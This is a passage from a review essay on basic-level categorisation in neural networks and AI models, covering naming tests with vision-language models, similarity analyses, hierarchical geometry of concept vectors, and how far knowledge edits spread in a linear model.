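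To find out how often children hear each kind of name, Rogers and McClelland counted words in recordings of mothers talking to their children. In one mother's speech, the most common basic names in every category were more frequent than the general name, and only 3 of 40 specific names occurred at all. This weakens Rosch and colleagues' earlier argument against word frequency as an explanation, which rested partly on counts from written documents in which some basic names were rarer than their general names.

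In the first simulation, each basic name appeared three times as often as each general or specific name. After 400 rounds of training, the network's representations separated plants from animals but confused finer distinctions. After 2,000 rounds, it named all 16 trees, flowers, birds and fish at the basic level. Its representations had developed from broad to fine, but it learned the basic names first. When Rogers and McClelland then damaged the network, it retained the general names best.

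In the second simulation, all names were equally frequent, and the basic-level advantage almost disappeared, but typicality still mattered. The network learned to call a sparrow "bird" before "sparrow", but learned to call a penguin "penguin" before "bird", which matches the exception seen in people.

The third simulation kept the names equally frequent and changed which items shared features. When items shared features only within groups such as birds or trees, basic names led throughout training. When they shared features only within plants or within animals, general names led. When the researchers assigned features at random, specific names led, probably because the network had practised each item's specific name most often. (For "animal" and "robin" to be equally frequent overall, each robin has to be called "robin" far more often than "animal".)

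Rogers and McClelland explain these results by generalisation. When the network learns to call an oak a tree, the change carries over to items with similar representations. This helps learning if those items have the same name and hinders it if they don't. Names are therefore easiest to learn for categories whose members are similar to each other and different from members of neighbouring categories, which is close to how Rosch and colleagues described the basic level. Rogers and McClelland consider word frequency secondary, since people presumably say "dog" so often because the word comes to mind easily. That is plausible, but they set the frequencies in their simulations by hand, so the simulations can't test it.

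### Hierarchy from word statistics

Language models learn from text rather than tables of features, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, replaced the table with a record of which words can follow which contexts. They trained models on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The strongest pattern in the record separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They also linked their model to the equations of Saxe and colleagues, which implies that stronger patterns are learned earlier in training.

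This result depends on the idealised assumption that the model can give every context whatever representation suits it best. The result about learning order also depends on replacing the usual training objective with squared error. Researchers have since tested the order in transformers, the networks behind current language models.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, make the simpler assumption that, after correcting for how common each word is, two words appear near each other more often the closer they are in WordNet's hierarchy. In text, they found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. For a regular tree in which every category has two subcategories, they proved that the main patterns in the word vectors split the tree from coarse to fine, apart from one pattern that depends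 only on depth. Plants, for example, separate from animals before birds separate from fish.

They tested the prediction on simple word vectors, computed from how often words appear together, and on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. Gemma uses its unembedding vectors to score each possible next word. They sampled up to 5,000 small trees under each starting word and measured how well the main directions in the real vectors matched the predicted ones. Both sets of vectors matched much better than they did with shuffled labels.

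Shuffled labels are an easy baseline, because any theory that gives related words similar vectors would beat them. Park and colleagues had found that in language models, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is almost at right angles to the parent's. They explained this pattern by what the model needs the vectors for. Nava and Wyart's stronger result is that co-occurrence alone produces nearly the same pattern, so a model doesn't need special machinery for hierarchies to form one. They left out ambiguous words, and their proof doesn't cover how transformers train.

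Their theory has no basic level, because co-occurrence falls by the same factor at every step of the tree. If a language model does have one, it must come from something the theory averages away, such as an unusually large gap between dogs and birds.

### How far an edit reaches in a linear model

Generalisation from one item to similar ones also makes an edit spread, and in a linear model we can calculate exactly how much. Let *h*_e be the hidden representation of the item to edit, and let the model's score for some property of that item be *w*·*h*_e, where *w* is a list of weights. An editor wants to change this score by δ while changing the weights as little as possible.

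1. The change in weights, Δ, has to satisfy Δ·*h*_e = δ.
2. Any part of Δ at right angles to *h*_e makes the change bigger without affecting the score. The smallest Δ therefore points along *h*_e.
3. Its size follows from step 1, which gives Δ = δ*h*_e / (*h*_e·*h*_e).
4. The score of another item *j* changes by Δ·*h*_j, which is δ(*h*_e·*h*_j) / (*h*_e·*h*_e).

The fraction in step 4 is the spread from *e* to *j*. Saxe and colleagues arrived at the same fraction for a trained network that learns a pine has some new property. The overlap *h*_e·*h*_j is the simplest case of gradient similarity, which some unlearning researchers use to predict damage.

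To illustrate the formula in the toy world, suppose the hidden layer has one unit for each of the 22 features, and a category word switches on exactly the units for the features all its members share. "Labrador" then has five active units, "dog" has four and "animal" has one. The table shows how much of an edit reaches each of the other words.

| Edited word | Labrador | Pekingese | Any kind of bird | "Dog" | "Animal" | Any kind of vehicle |
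|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers illustrate the reasoning and don't describe any real model. In this example, edits spread more strongly down the hierarchy than up. An edit to "animal" reaches "dog" in full, while an edit to "dog" reaches "animal" at only a quarter of its strength. Broader edits also require a larger change in the weights. The length of Δ is δ for "animal", 0.5δ for "dog" and 0.45δ for "Labrador".

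### Two predictions

One prediction is that spread drops sharply at the edge of the basic category. The spread of an edit to "Labrador" falls from 0.8 for the other dog to 0.2 for a bird, because three of the Labrador's five features belong to dogs in general. If each level contributed one feature, the spread would fall in even steps, from 1 to 0.67 to 0.33 to 0. A sharp drop at the basic boundary would suggest that most of the shared features belong to the basic level.

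It wouldn't show that levels matter beyond similarity, because the formula includes overlaps but has no term for level. Levels would improve the prediction only if the actual spread differed from the formula's prediction in a way that followed the taxonomy.

The size of the drop also depends on the representation. A network trained as Saxe and colleagues describe wouldn't have one unit per feature. For the toy world, their equations give a spread from "Labrador" of 0.50 to the other dog and 0.08 to a bird. The largest drop is now between the two breeds, although the features haven't changed. A fair test therefore has to start from overlaps measured inside the model rather than from people's lists of features.

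How far an edit spreads also depends on the stage of training. When the same network has learned only to tell animals from vehicles, an edit to "Labrador" reaches every animal in full. Once it can tell dogs from birds, the edit still reaches every dog in full but reaches birds at only 0.11 of full strength. Saxe and colleagues use this narrowing to explain why young children extend a new fact about one animal to distant relatives and older children don't. It also implies that the same edit should spread further in an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) than in the finished model.

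The other prediction is that an edit to a broad category spreads to everything within it. In the toy world, removing something from "animal" removes it from every animal. A safety engineer would want an edit to "weapon" to spread this way, but the prediction could fail for at least three reasons.

### What would break complete downward spread

The first is that a model may not represent a category word by what its members share. In the theory of Nava and Wyart, "bird" is one more word in the tree, with its own pattern of co-occurrence. Their fitted curve for the overlap of two words *d* steps apart is 1.967*e*^(−1.235*d*). If the formula for spread applied to those vectors, an edit to "bird" would reach a word one step below it at only 0.29, and one two steps below at 0.08. It would also reach the parent "animal" at 0.29, because the curve depends only on distance.

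If the category word is instead the average of its members, the spread to them averages exactly 1, but it is higher for typical members than for atypical ones. Suppose a sparrow and a robin have two features, wings and flight, while a penguin has only wings. An edit to the average of these three birds has a spread of 1.15 to the sparrow and the robin, and 0.69 to the penguin. Similarly, an edit to "weapon" might spread more to guns than to screwdrivers.

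Real models are also nonlinear. Even if the change in an internal score spreads smoothly, the answer a user sees may change abruptly. Suppose an answer leads its nearest rival by 1.5 for every animal, and an edit lowers its score for Labradors by 2. With the spreads in the table, the score falls by 1.6 for the Pekingese, which changes the answer, and by 0.4 for a bird, which doesn't. From the outputs, the edit would seem to stop at the boundary between dogs and birds, even though the underlying change was gradual. If the lead had been 1.7, the answer for the Pekingese would have stayed the same too.

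Finally, many editors don't make the smallest change to the weights. Rank-one editors, the family of knowledge-editing methods that includes ROME, choose the change that least disturbs a layer's output on a large sample of ordinary text. The spread then becomes

(*h*_e·*C*⁻¹*h*_j) / (*h*_e·*C*⁻¹*h*_e),

where *C* is a table of how the hidden values vary together across that text. The weighting discounts directions that many inputs use, and the features that all animals share are directions of exactly this kind.

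Suppose the editor in the toy world computes *C* from the eight kinds and the six category words, each with its own representation. With so few words *C* has no true inverse, so the editor uses the pseudo-inverse. An edit to "dog" then changes "dog" but neither breed. A real model processes far more inputs than it has hidden dimensions, so the cancellation would only be partial. The cancellation would also fail if "dog" were exactly the average of its members, because the spread to them would then still average 1 under any weighting of this kind. The same request to edit "dog" could therefore reach every breed or almost none, depending on how the model represents the word and which editor makes the change.

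## Naming tests: which level models choose when they label things

Rosch and colleagues found that students almost always used basic-level names for pictures. Researchers have since given the same task to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. The results depend heavily on the pictures, the prompt and the scoring. One study found that two models use basic-level names in just over half of cases. An earlier study found that two other models usually call a kingfisher "kingfisher" rather than "bird".

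### Basic names in just over half of answers

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) gave 28,250 pictures from 565 categories to Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, two small open models. The prompt asked for the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic if it contained the category's label, so "An airplane on a runway" counted for a picture of an airplane. Llama's answers contained the label 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. Without the request for brevity, the models often wrote long descriptions that showed no clear preference for any level.

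Sawyer and colleagues took 50% as the threshold for a human-like preference because the basic name is the one people use most. This threshold is hard to justify. If answers are spread over three levels, one level can be the most common with only 40%. Sawyer and colleagues describe the remaining answers as superordinate or subordinate names, but the score doesn't distinguish these from mistakes or synonyms, which would fail the word match too. And since Rosch's students gave basic names about 99% of the time, 52% is not very close to human behaviour.

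Word matching also makes the result depend on how English forms words. "Fire truck" counts as basic because it contains "truck", although it is a specific name, and "terrier" counts as a miss because it doesn't contain "dog". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of matching in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models*, using answers that people had placed on a tree of species by hand. Looking for a label inside the answer gave the right place for 24% of answers, compared with 47% for the best automatic method they tested.

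They recommend two scores instead. Precision is the share of the answer's path down the tree that lies on the correct path, and recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers. Calling a train "a mode of transport" is true but vague, so it scores 1 for precision and 0.75 for recall. With scores like these, Sawyer and colleagues could have separated vague answers from wrong ones.

Another problem is that the labels were chosen partly for how common they are. They come from ecoset, a picture collection that Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) describe in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning*. The researchers ranked English nouns by how often they occur in American film and television subtitles and how concrete people find them, and took the top 3,500. From these they kept the nouns they judged to be basic, such as "dog" but not "terrier" or "animal". A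 model that simply used common words would probably score well.

Expert prompting lowered the rate to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. The prompt told the model to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, claim to be one, and then describe the picture. Sawyer and colleagues see a parallel with the experts that Tanaka and Taylor tested, who used more specific names in their own field. But they didn't count specific names, so the lower rates may not reflect a shift to more specific names. They also cut off every answer after 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the sentence about being an expert used up some of those, so some answers may have ended before the model named the object.

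The paper's significance tests contain errors. The test compares two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ pictures, where *p* is the rate in both samples combined:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. With 50 pictures per category, there were 10,200 pictures in biological categories and 18,050 in the others. The printed counts then give much smaller values than the printed *z* statistics:

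| Comparison | Model | Basic names | *z* as printed | *z* from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt against expert prompt | Llama | 60.3% and 54.4% | 77 | 14.0 |
| | Molmo | 52.3% and 49.2% | 17 | 7.3 |
| Biological against other, ordinary prompt | Llama | 63.0% and 58.8% | 38 | 7.0 |
| | Molmo | 54.0% and 51.3% | 30 | 4.4 |
| Biological against other, expert prompt | Llama | 60.0% and 51.3% | 50 | 14.1 |
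| | Molmo | 48.9% and 49.4% | 9 | −0.7 |

Both main findings keep their direction after the correction. The models use basic names less often under the expert prompt, and under the ordinary prompt they use them more often for biological categories than for others. Only Molmo's biological difference under the expert prompt disappears. Even the corrected values are probably too high for the biological comparison, because the formula treats 50 pictures of acorns as 50 independent cases. If a model gave the same kind of answer to every picture in a category, the sample would effectively be 565 categories, and Llama's value of 7.0 would fall to about 1.

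### Specific names for birds and dogs

Leong and Lake (2024) had already found a different pattern in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in GPT-4V's conceptual hierarchies*. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA pictures of ten kinds each of dogs, birds, trees and flowers on white backgrounds, and asked for a quick answer of one or two words. GPT-4V answered each prompt ten times. For LLaVA, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the basic and specific names.

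Both models used specific names for birds and dogs more than 75% of the time, but mostly chose "tree" for trees. In all four categories, they used specific names more often than people who named the same pictures did. Some of the disagreement with Sawyer and colleagues may come from the scoring. Leong and Lake counted "Beagle dog" as a specific name, whereas a search for the word "dog" would count it as basic.

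Leong and Lake also tested whether the models could recognise the specific kinds, using true-or-false questions such as whether a picture contained a collie. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4V scored at least 0.98 on all the basic names and at least 0.99 on kinds of dog, bird and flower, but only 0.49 on kinds of tree, where LLaVA scored 0.59. So the models may well say "tree" because they can't tell one kind from another. Rosch and colleagues could largely rule out such ignorance in their students. Leong and Lake didn't ask about superordinates such as "animal", so their study can't show that models favour basic names over both broader and more specific ones.

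Telling the models to act as experts had no detectable effect on LLaVA. GPT-4V gave more specific names in its assigned field, as human experts do, but its answers in other fields sometimes changed too, which human experts' answers aren't known to do. On ordinary photographs of dogs, it used the basic name 77% of the time by default, 49% when told to act as a dog expert and 91% when told to act as an expert on something else.

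Leong and Lake suggest that the prompt makes the model play a role, which can be that of a novice. A technical report from the Wharton business school fits this reading, because it found that telling models they are experts doesn't make them more accurate on difficult factual questions, even when the expertise matches the field. The 77% is also a reversal, since GPT-4V had mostly given the breed when the dogs were shown on white backgrounds. The model's preferred level therefore changes with the set of photographs and is not very stable.

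### Newer models: habit and ignorance

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, to name flowers, foods, pets, cars and aircraft. A language model graded the answers, counting "dog" for a Samoyed as generic and "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler as slightly too broad. For cars and aircraft, where the correct label was a particular vehicle model, almost 75% of Qwen's answers were generic.

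When Angheben and colleagues took 64 answers per picture and kept the best one, the answers became much more specific. They conclude that the model has more detailed knowledge than its usual answers show. They are probably right, but their method overstates how much more. Choosing the best answer requires the correct label, so a model that gives a different breed each time will sometimes be counted as right by chance.

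They then trained the model to be as specific as it had been in its best attempts. The training pictures showed only birds, but the model also became more specific about other subjects, without making more mistakes. Human expertise doesn't seem to spread this way, since the bird experts in Tanaka and Taylor's study were novices about dogs. The training seems to have changed the model's general habit of answering, and the level a model uses in its answers may often reflect only such a habit.

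Simply asking for more detail works less well. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) tested 13 models and found that such prompts produce more specific answers but also more wrong ones.

Stronger models still have trouble naming specific categories. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that all the models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, became less accurate as the categories became finer. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports similar problems on WorldVQA, a test of recognising particular things. The leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.4%, and models often answered "flower" when the correct answer was a species. A model that can't identify the species may answer "flower" whether or not it has a basic level.

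### From a kind of dog to "dog" or "animal"

Text-only tests avoid the problem of recognising pictures. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and fir trees. They then gave eight models, two of which could also process pictures, up to ten of the most readily named kinds of each thing. The kinds filled the first blank in "… are types of …", and the model's choice was the category name that made the sentence most probable.

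With 187 basic names to choose from, the models picked the right one 84% to 98% of the time. With only 12 superordinate names, they were right 38% to 64% of the time, even though random guessing would be right more often with the superordinate names (about 8% of the time) than with the basic ones (0.5%).

Pedrotti and colleagues offer two simpler explanations for what looks like a strong basic-level advantage. The specific name often contains the basic one, as *abete di Natale* (Christmas fir) contains *abete*. Specific kinds may also appear in texts with their basic name more often than with their superordinate. Some of the 12 superordinates are also hard to tell apart, such as "furniture" and "furnishing". Repeating the test without the kinds whose names contain the basic name would remove the first problem.

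The models matched people less well on which kinds are typical. Pedrotti and colleagues paired the kind that people named most readily with the one they named least readily, and checked which one the model rated as the more probable member of the category. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 42% and 73%, depending on the model and on how many kinds people had listed.

When the models listed kinds themselves, their top five overlapped with people's by at most 24%. This is a hard test of typicality because kinds of dog are more alike than kinds of animal. Studies that measure typicality through distances between representations mostly use broader categories.

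### Separating a habit of language from a level

The main objection to all this evidence is that models learn from human writing, so they may say "dog" simply because people do. Naming tests would then reveal which words usually go with which pictures, but not how the model organises its representations. In Rogers and McClelland's simulations, the basic-level advantage in naming almost disappeared when all names were equally frequent. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the language half of a model strongly affects which colour names it uses, independently of how it processes images. Angheben and colleagues also suspect that models give generic answers because generic words are more common in training data.

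Overall word frequency can't fully explain which words models choose. "Bird" must be far more common than "kingfisher", yet GPT-4V and LLaVA favoured specific names for birds. In the Italian study, five models put "bulldog" among their top five dogs, although the word is rarer in Italian text than "chihuahua", which people listed more readily.

The objection is stronger when it is about how often people use each name for a given kind of picture. Someone who posts a photograph of a kingfisher probably labels it "kingfisher". Leong and Lake suspect that models learned to be specific from hobbyists' photographs and research collections of dog breeds labeled this way. If they are right, people's labeling habits would explain both the basic names and the specific ones without any preferred level.

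A habit of language alone might affect some edits. For example, an eraser that acts only when the prompt names the target depends on the names people use. But such a habit gives no reason to expect that changing the model's representation of "gun" will spread differently from changing its representation of "weapon".

Statistical controls can help with existing words. Outsiders can't count the words in a model's training data, so *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), a study of concrete and abstract words, suggests using counts from large open text collections together with how predictable each word is to the model, or choosing words that match on frequency. For naming, researchers would also need to count captions, since what people write under pictures of kingfishers matters more than how often "kingfisher" occurs in books.

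Invented names would give a cleaner test. Suppose researchers make up eight kinds of creature, which form four middle groups and two broad ones, and give most of the shared features to the middle groups. They could then teach a model the names on two schedules:

- The model sees each kind with each of its three names 12 times. A broad name then occurs 48 times, a middle name 24 and a narrow name 12, so overall frequency favours the broad names.
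- Every name occurs 48 times. Each kind then appears with its broad name 12 times, its middle name 24 and its narrow name 48, so practice with each kind favours the narrow names.

If the model preferred the middle-level names on both schedules, neither kind of frequency could explain the preference. The researchers could then move the shared features to the broad groups without changing the names or schedules. If the features caused the preference, the model should now prefer the broad groups' names. All the names would need to have the same number of tokens, and the pictures would need to be unlike anything the model has a word for.

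Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, study how people and vision-language models attach new names to new visual concepts. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) taught models arbitrary names for shapes, including random strings, people's names such as "Mary" and ordinary words such as "cup". No one seems to have combined such teaching with a three-level taxonomy.

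In the second study, a simple classifier could identify the shapes from the models' representations more accurately after the models had learned the names. Teaching the names had changed the structure that a naming test is supposed to reveal, so researchers would have to measure the representations before and after teaching the names.

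## Measurements inside models: prototypes, clusters and hierarchies

Naming tests may show only habits of language, so researchers also look at a model's representations directly. They can't compare two systems number by number, because a network's units don't correspond to those of another network or to points in a brain scan. Representational similarity analysis gets round this by comparing which pairs of items each system treats as alike. With a lizard, a dog and a fern, it works like this:

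1. Researchers show all three to each system and record each response as a list of numbers.
2. For each of the three pairs, they compute a dissimilarity, often one minus the correlation between the two lists.
3. They rank the pairs from most to least alike within each system, then correlate the two rankings.

Suppose the dissimilarities come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | People | Model |
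|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.4 (rank 1) | 0.6 (rank 2) |
| Lizard and fern | 0.8 (rank 2) | 0.3 (rank 1) |
| Dog and fern | 0.9 (rank 3) | 0.9 (rank 3) |

For *n* pairs whose ranks differ by *d*, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]. Here it is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The model's results match people's for the dog and the fern but group the lizard with the fern.

Real comparisons use far more items. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) scored networks on 1,484 kinds of object, which make about 1.1 million pairs. Its human data come from a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. In the example above, people would pick the fern and the model would pick the dog. Whether two objects go together depends heavily on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations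 from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. Researchers can therefore choose the level they test by choosing the triplets.

### Where models and people agree best

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain broadly different things, and fine triplets contain things from one category. Class-boundary triplets test whether a model can tell where a category ends. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

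| Kind of triplet | Ordinary vision models | Agreement among people | Models after training on human-like judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36% to 57% | 62% | 66% to 69% |
| Fine | 46% to 63% | 66% | 59% to 63% |
| Class boundary | 70% to 94% | 89% | up to 93% |

The 36% came from an image classifier that did barely better than guessing on coarse triplets. It represented images of lizards as close to images of some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Google's multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

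Agreement is clearly best at class boundaries, but this does not show a basic level. People also agree with each other most on these triplets, so the questions are probably easier. A class boundary can also lie at any level. For example, 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the picture collection that many classifiers learn from, are breeds of dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on ecoset, whose labels are basic-level nouns. Those networks had severe difficulty matching people's similarity judgments, so basic-level labels are evidently not enough to give a network human-like similarities.

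A model's uncertainty can substitute for reaction time. In the same experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this uncertainty by how evenly the model's similarities were spread over the three pairs in a triplet, and compared it with how long people took to answer. For ordinary models, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.43 at class boundaries and never above 0.18 elsewhere. Models are thus uncertain about some of the same boundary cases that people are slow to answer, but this doesn't show which level of category is easiest for either.

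Muttenthaler and colleagues produced the last column of the table by fitting one model to human judgments, using it to label many new triplets, and training other models to match those labels. Pictures from the same basic category then moved closer together, pictures from the same superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and pictures from different superordinates moved apart. A human-like hierarchy requires this order, but some of it may come from the procedure, which picked triplets from clusters that already had such a structure.

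### How the level of the training labels matters

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained small image networks on the same pictures with labels at different levels. The pictures covered 30 basic categories, such as banana and van, which belonged to ten superordinate categories. One network learned only the basic labels and another only the superordinate labels. Two more learned both, in opposite orders.

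The researchers then compared each network's representations with brain scans of three people looking at pictures from the same categories. The average correlation was 0.54 for the network that learned superordinate labels and then basic labels, 0.50 for the one that learned only basic labels, and 0.42 for the one that learned only superordinate labels. Only the difference between 0.54 and 0.42 was statistically significant.

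The networks ranked differently on odd-one-out choices. When two of the three objects shared a superordinate, as in lemon, orange and minivan, the networks that had learned superordinate labels matched people about 90% of the time, and the basic-only network 87%. When all three came from different superordinates, the superordinate-only network did best, with 63% against 59% for basic-only. When all three shared a superordinate, as in lemon, orange and banana, the basic-only network scored 56% and the superordinate-only network 59%, a difference that could be chance, even though basic labels should help most with these triplets. The superordinate-only network had learned a good deal about basic categories without their labels. A simple classifier could identify the right basic category from its representations for 80% of pictures, compared with 87% for the network trained on basic labels.

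The benefit of superordinate labels may depend little on whether the taxonomy is correct. Ahn and colleagues also trained a network on meaningless groups, one of which might contain flutes, lemons and lions, before teaching it the basic labels. This network sometimes did nearly as well as the one that started with real superordinates. They also cite a 2018 study by Peterson and colleagues, in which basic labels produced more human-like similarities than subordinate ones. Ahn and colleagues conclude that coarser labels help in general and that the basic level isn't special in this respect.

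Mehta and Bonner took this much further. They sorted the ImageNet pictures into between 2 and 64 groups by splitting them along the main directions of variation in another network's representations, so that three splits give eight groups. A network trained to tell eight groups apart agreed with brain recordings from people and monkeys at least as well as the same network trained on all 1,000 classes. It also agreed with human similarity judgments better than any other model they tested, including much larger ones such as CLIP and DINOv3. Training on eight groups defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also gave better agreement with similarity judgments than training on the 1,000 classes.

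Groups based on raw pixels, which reflect things like brightness, didn't work. A likely reason is that they put different lions in different groups, whereas Ahn and colleagues' random groups kept all the lions together.

These scores mostly reflect broad distinctions. The full set of 1,854 objects makes about 1.7 million pairs, and only about 21,000 of them join two of the 205 living things, so a network could confuse most animals with each other and still score well. Mehta and Bonner also tested nothing between 64 and 1,000 classes, which is where a vocabulary of basic names would fall (ecoset has 565). Their results show that people's similarity judgments have a strong coarse structure that ordinary classifiers lack, but not whether an intermediate number of classes would do better still.

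Coarse labels may also suit single objects better than whole scenes. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that language-model representations best explained people's similarity judgments, and suggests that networks trained on categories lose detail when they reduce a rich scene to fixed labels.

### Clusters match people's categories, but typicality barely does

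Earlier work on image networks mostly tried to build typicality in. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) represents a category by the average and spread of each feature among its typical members, and weights each feature by its importance to the category. A picture's distance from the prototype is Σ *w*(*j*) |*f*(*j*) − *m*(*j*)|, summed over the features *j*, where *f* is the picture's value, *m* is the average and *w* is the weight. Someone has to decide which members are typical before computing this prototype. Such a score can be useful, but it isn't evidence that networks rank members as people do.

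Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised three sets of human ratings from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 models ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

They began by sorting the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, using a standard program called k-means. They then measured the match with adjusted mutual information. Mutual information (MI) is how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category, and the adjustment removes the overlap expected by chance:

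AMI = (MI − chance MI) / (maximum MI − chance MI)

Suppose four birds and four pieces of furniture are sorted into two clusters. If one cluster holds all the birds and the other all the furniture, the score is 1. If each cluster holds two of each, the score is about zero, because knowing which cluster an item is in doesn't help you tell whether it is a bird or a piece of furniture.

The models averaged about 0.45 on their input embeddings, the vectors for each word before any processing, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size mattered little for English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and simple word vectors from the early 2010s did about as well as current models. This fits the idea that plain word statistics already contain much of the hierarchy.

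To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how closely each item's vector aligned in direction with the vector for its category's name. If "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, the order matches people's judgment that robins are more typical birds. They computed the rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance scores matched people's ratings much more closely.

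Input embeddings may not be a fair test. Many models split a word into pieces, about 2.2 per item in the Llama family, and Shani and colleagues averaged the pieces' vectors. A piece of "penguin" may occur in many unrelated words, so the meaning has to be put together in later layers. Shani and colleagues reply that the number of pieces doesn't predict the results, and that people in the original experiments also saw words in isolation. They also put each word in the sentence "This is a …" and tested vectors from later layers, which matched human typicality even less well. This is their best reply, but they chose the layer that formed the best clusters, and another layer might have matched typicality better.

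A neutral sentence may not be enough context either. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave 23 models a word in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about its category, its appearance or a typical situation. Each change of prompt shifted the vectors of different words in different directions. The most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation, so no single vector captures a concept in all its uses. A better test of typicality might take the vectors from a question about the category.

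Using the category's name is also a problem, because family resemblance depends on how a robin compares with other birds, not with the word "bird". Penguins could lie at the edge of a model's bird vectors even if its vector for "bird" isn't at the center. Comparing each item with the average of the other members would be closer to what Rosch and Mervis measured.

The method used to obtain similarities from a model can greatly change the result. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested the older model GPT-3. Similarities computed from the features it attributed to things explained 89% of the variation in similarities computed from people's feature lists. When GPT-3 rated pairs directly, its ratings explained only 32%. The weak correlations that Shani and colleagues found therefore don't prove that the models lack information about typicality.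 Still, Pedrotti and colleagues also found only modest agreement using a different method, an Italian sentence-completion test.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information a cluster carries about individual items to the scatter of items within clusters, and lower is better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters. But k-means found those clusters in the models' own vectors by reducing this same scatter, so they have a built-in advantage over categories that psychologists drew up decades earlier.

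The score could in principle help locate a preferred level, because finer clusters reduce the scatter but carry more information about each item. But the human categories in these data are mostly superordinate, such as furniture and fruit, so the study can't compare levels.

### How "corgi" can contain "dog"

Clusters show which items belong together but not how a model links a category to its members. Park and colleagues, who found that the step from a parent concept to a child is almost at right angles to the parent, proposed a geometry for that link. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, summarise it. A category such as "dog" has one direction that stands for being a dog at all, and a separate small space in which each breed is a corner of a shape. A breed's vector is the sum of the two parts:

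"corgi" = "dog" + "corgi, given that it is a dog"

In a three-dimensional space, "dog" might be (2, 0, 0), the part specific to corgis (0, 1, 0) and the part specific to greyhounds (0, 0, 1). A corgi is then (2, 1, 0) and a greyhound (2, 0, 1). Under the overlap formula for linear models, an edit to "dog" would reach both breeds in full, and an edit to "corgi" would reach "greyhound" at 4/5 strength. If real models had exactly this geometry, and editing methods worked in the same space, edits to broad concepts would spread to the narrower concepts under them, as a safety engineer would want.

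The geometry has only partly held up. Nava and Wyart dispute the explanation more than the pattern, since word co-occurrence alone produces a very similar pattern. Hu and colleagues raise a more serious problem for edits. They consider steering with one fixed vector a useful approximation that leaves out part of a concept's meaning, and the same presumably applies to a single direction for "weapon" or for harm.

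Muchane and colleagues used the geometry to design a tool for analysing models, in which each general feature has its own set of specific ones. It reconstructed vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, better than a standard tool did. One general feature responded to marriage, with specific features for engagement and divorce. Divorce is related to marriage but isn't a kind of marriage, so a hierarchy of this sort can group concepts by topic as well as by kind.

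None of this singles out a middle level. The formula is the same for "animal" and "dog" as for "dog" and "corgi".

### Why a feature for "dog" can miss corgis

Muchane and colleagues modified the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representations into features. It turns a representation *x* into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* by adding up the features' vectors, each multiplied by its strength. It is trained to rebuild *x* accurately from few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for something a person can recognise.

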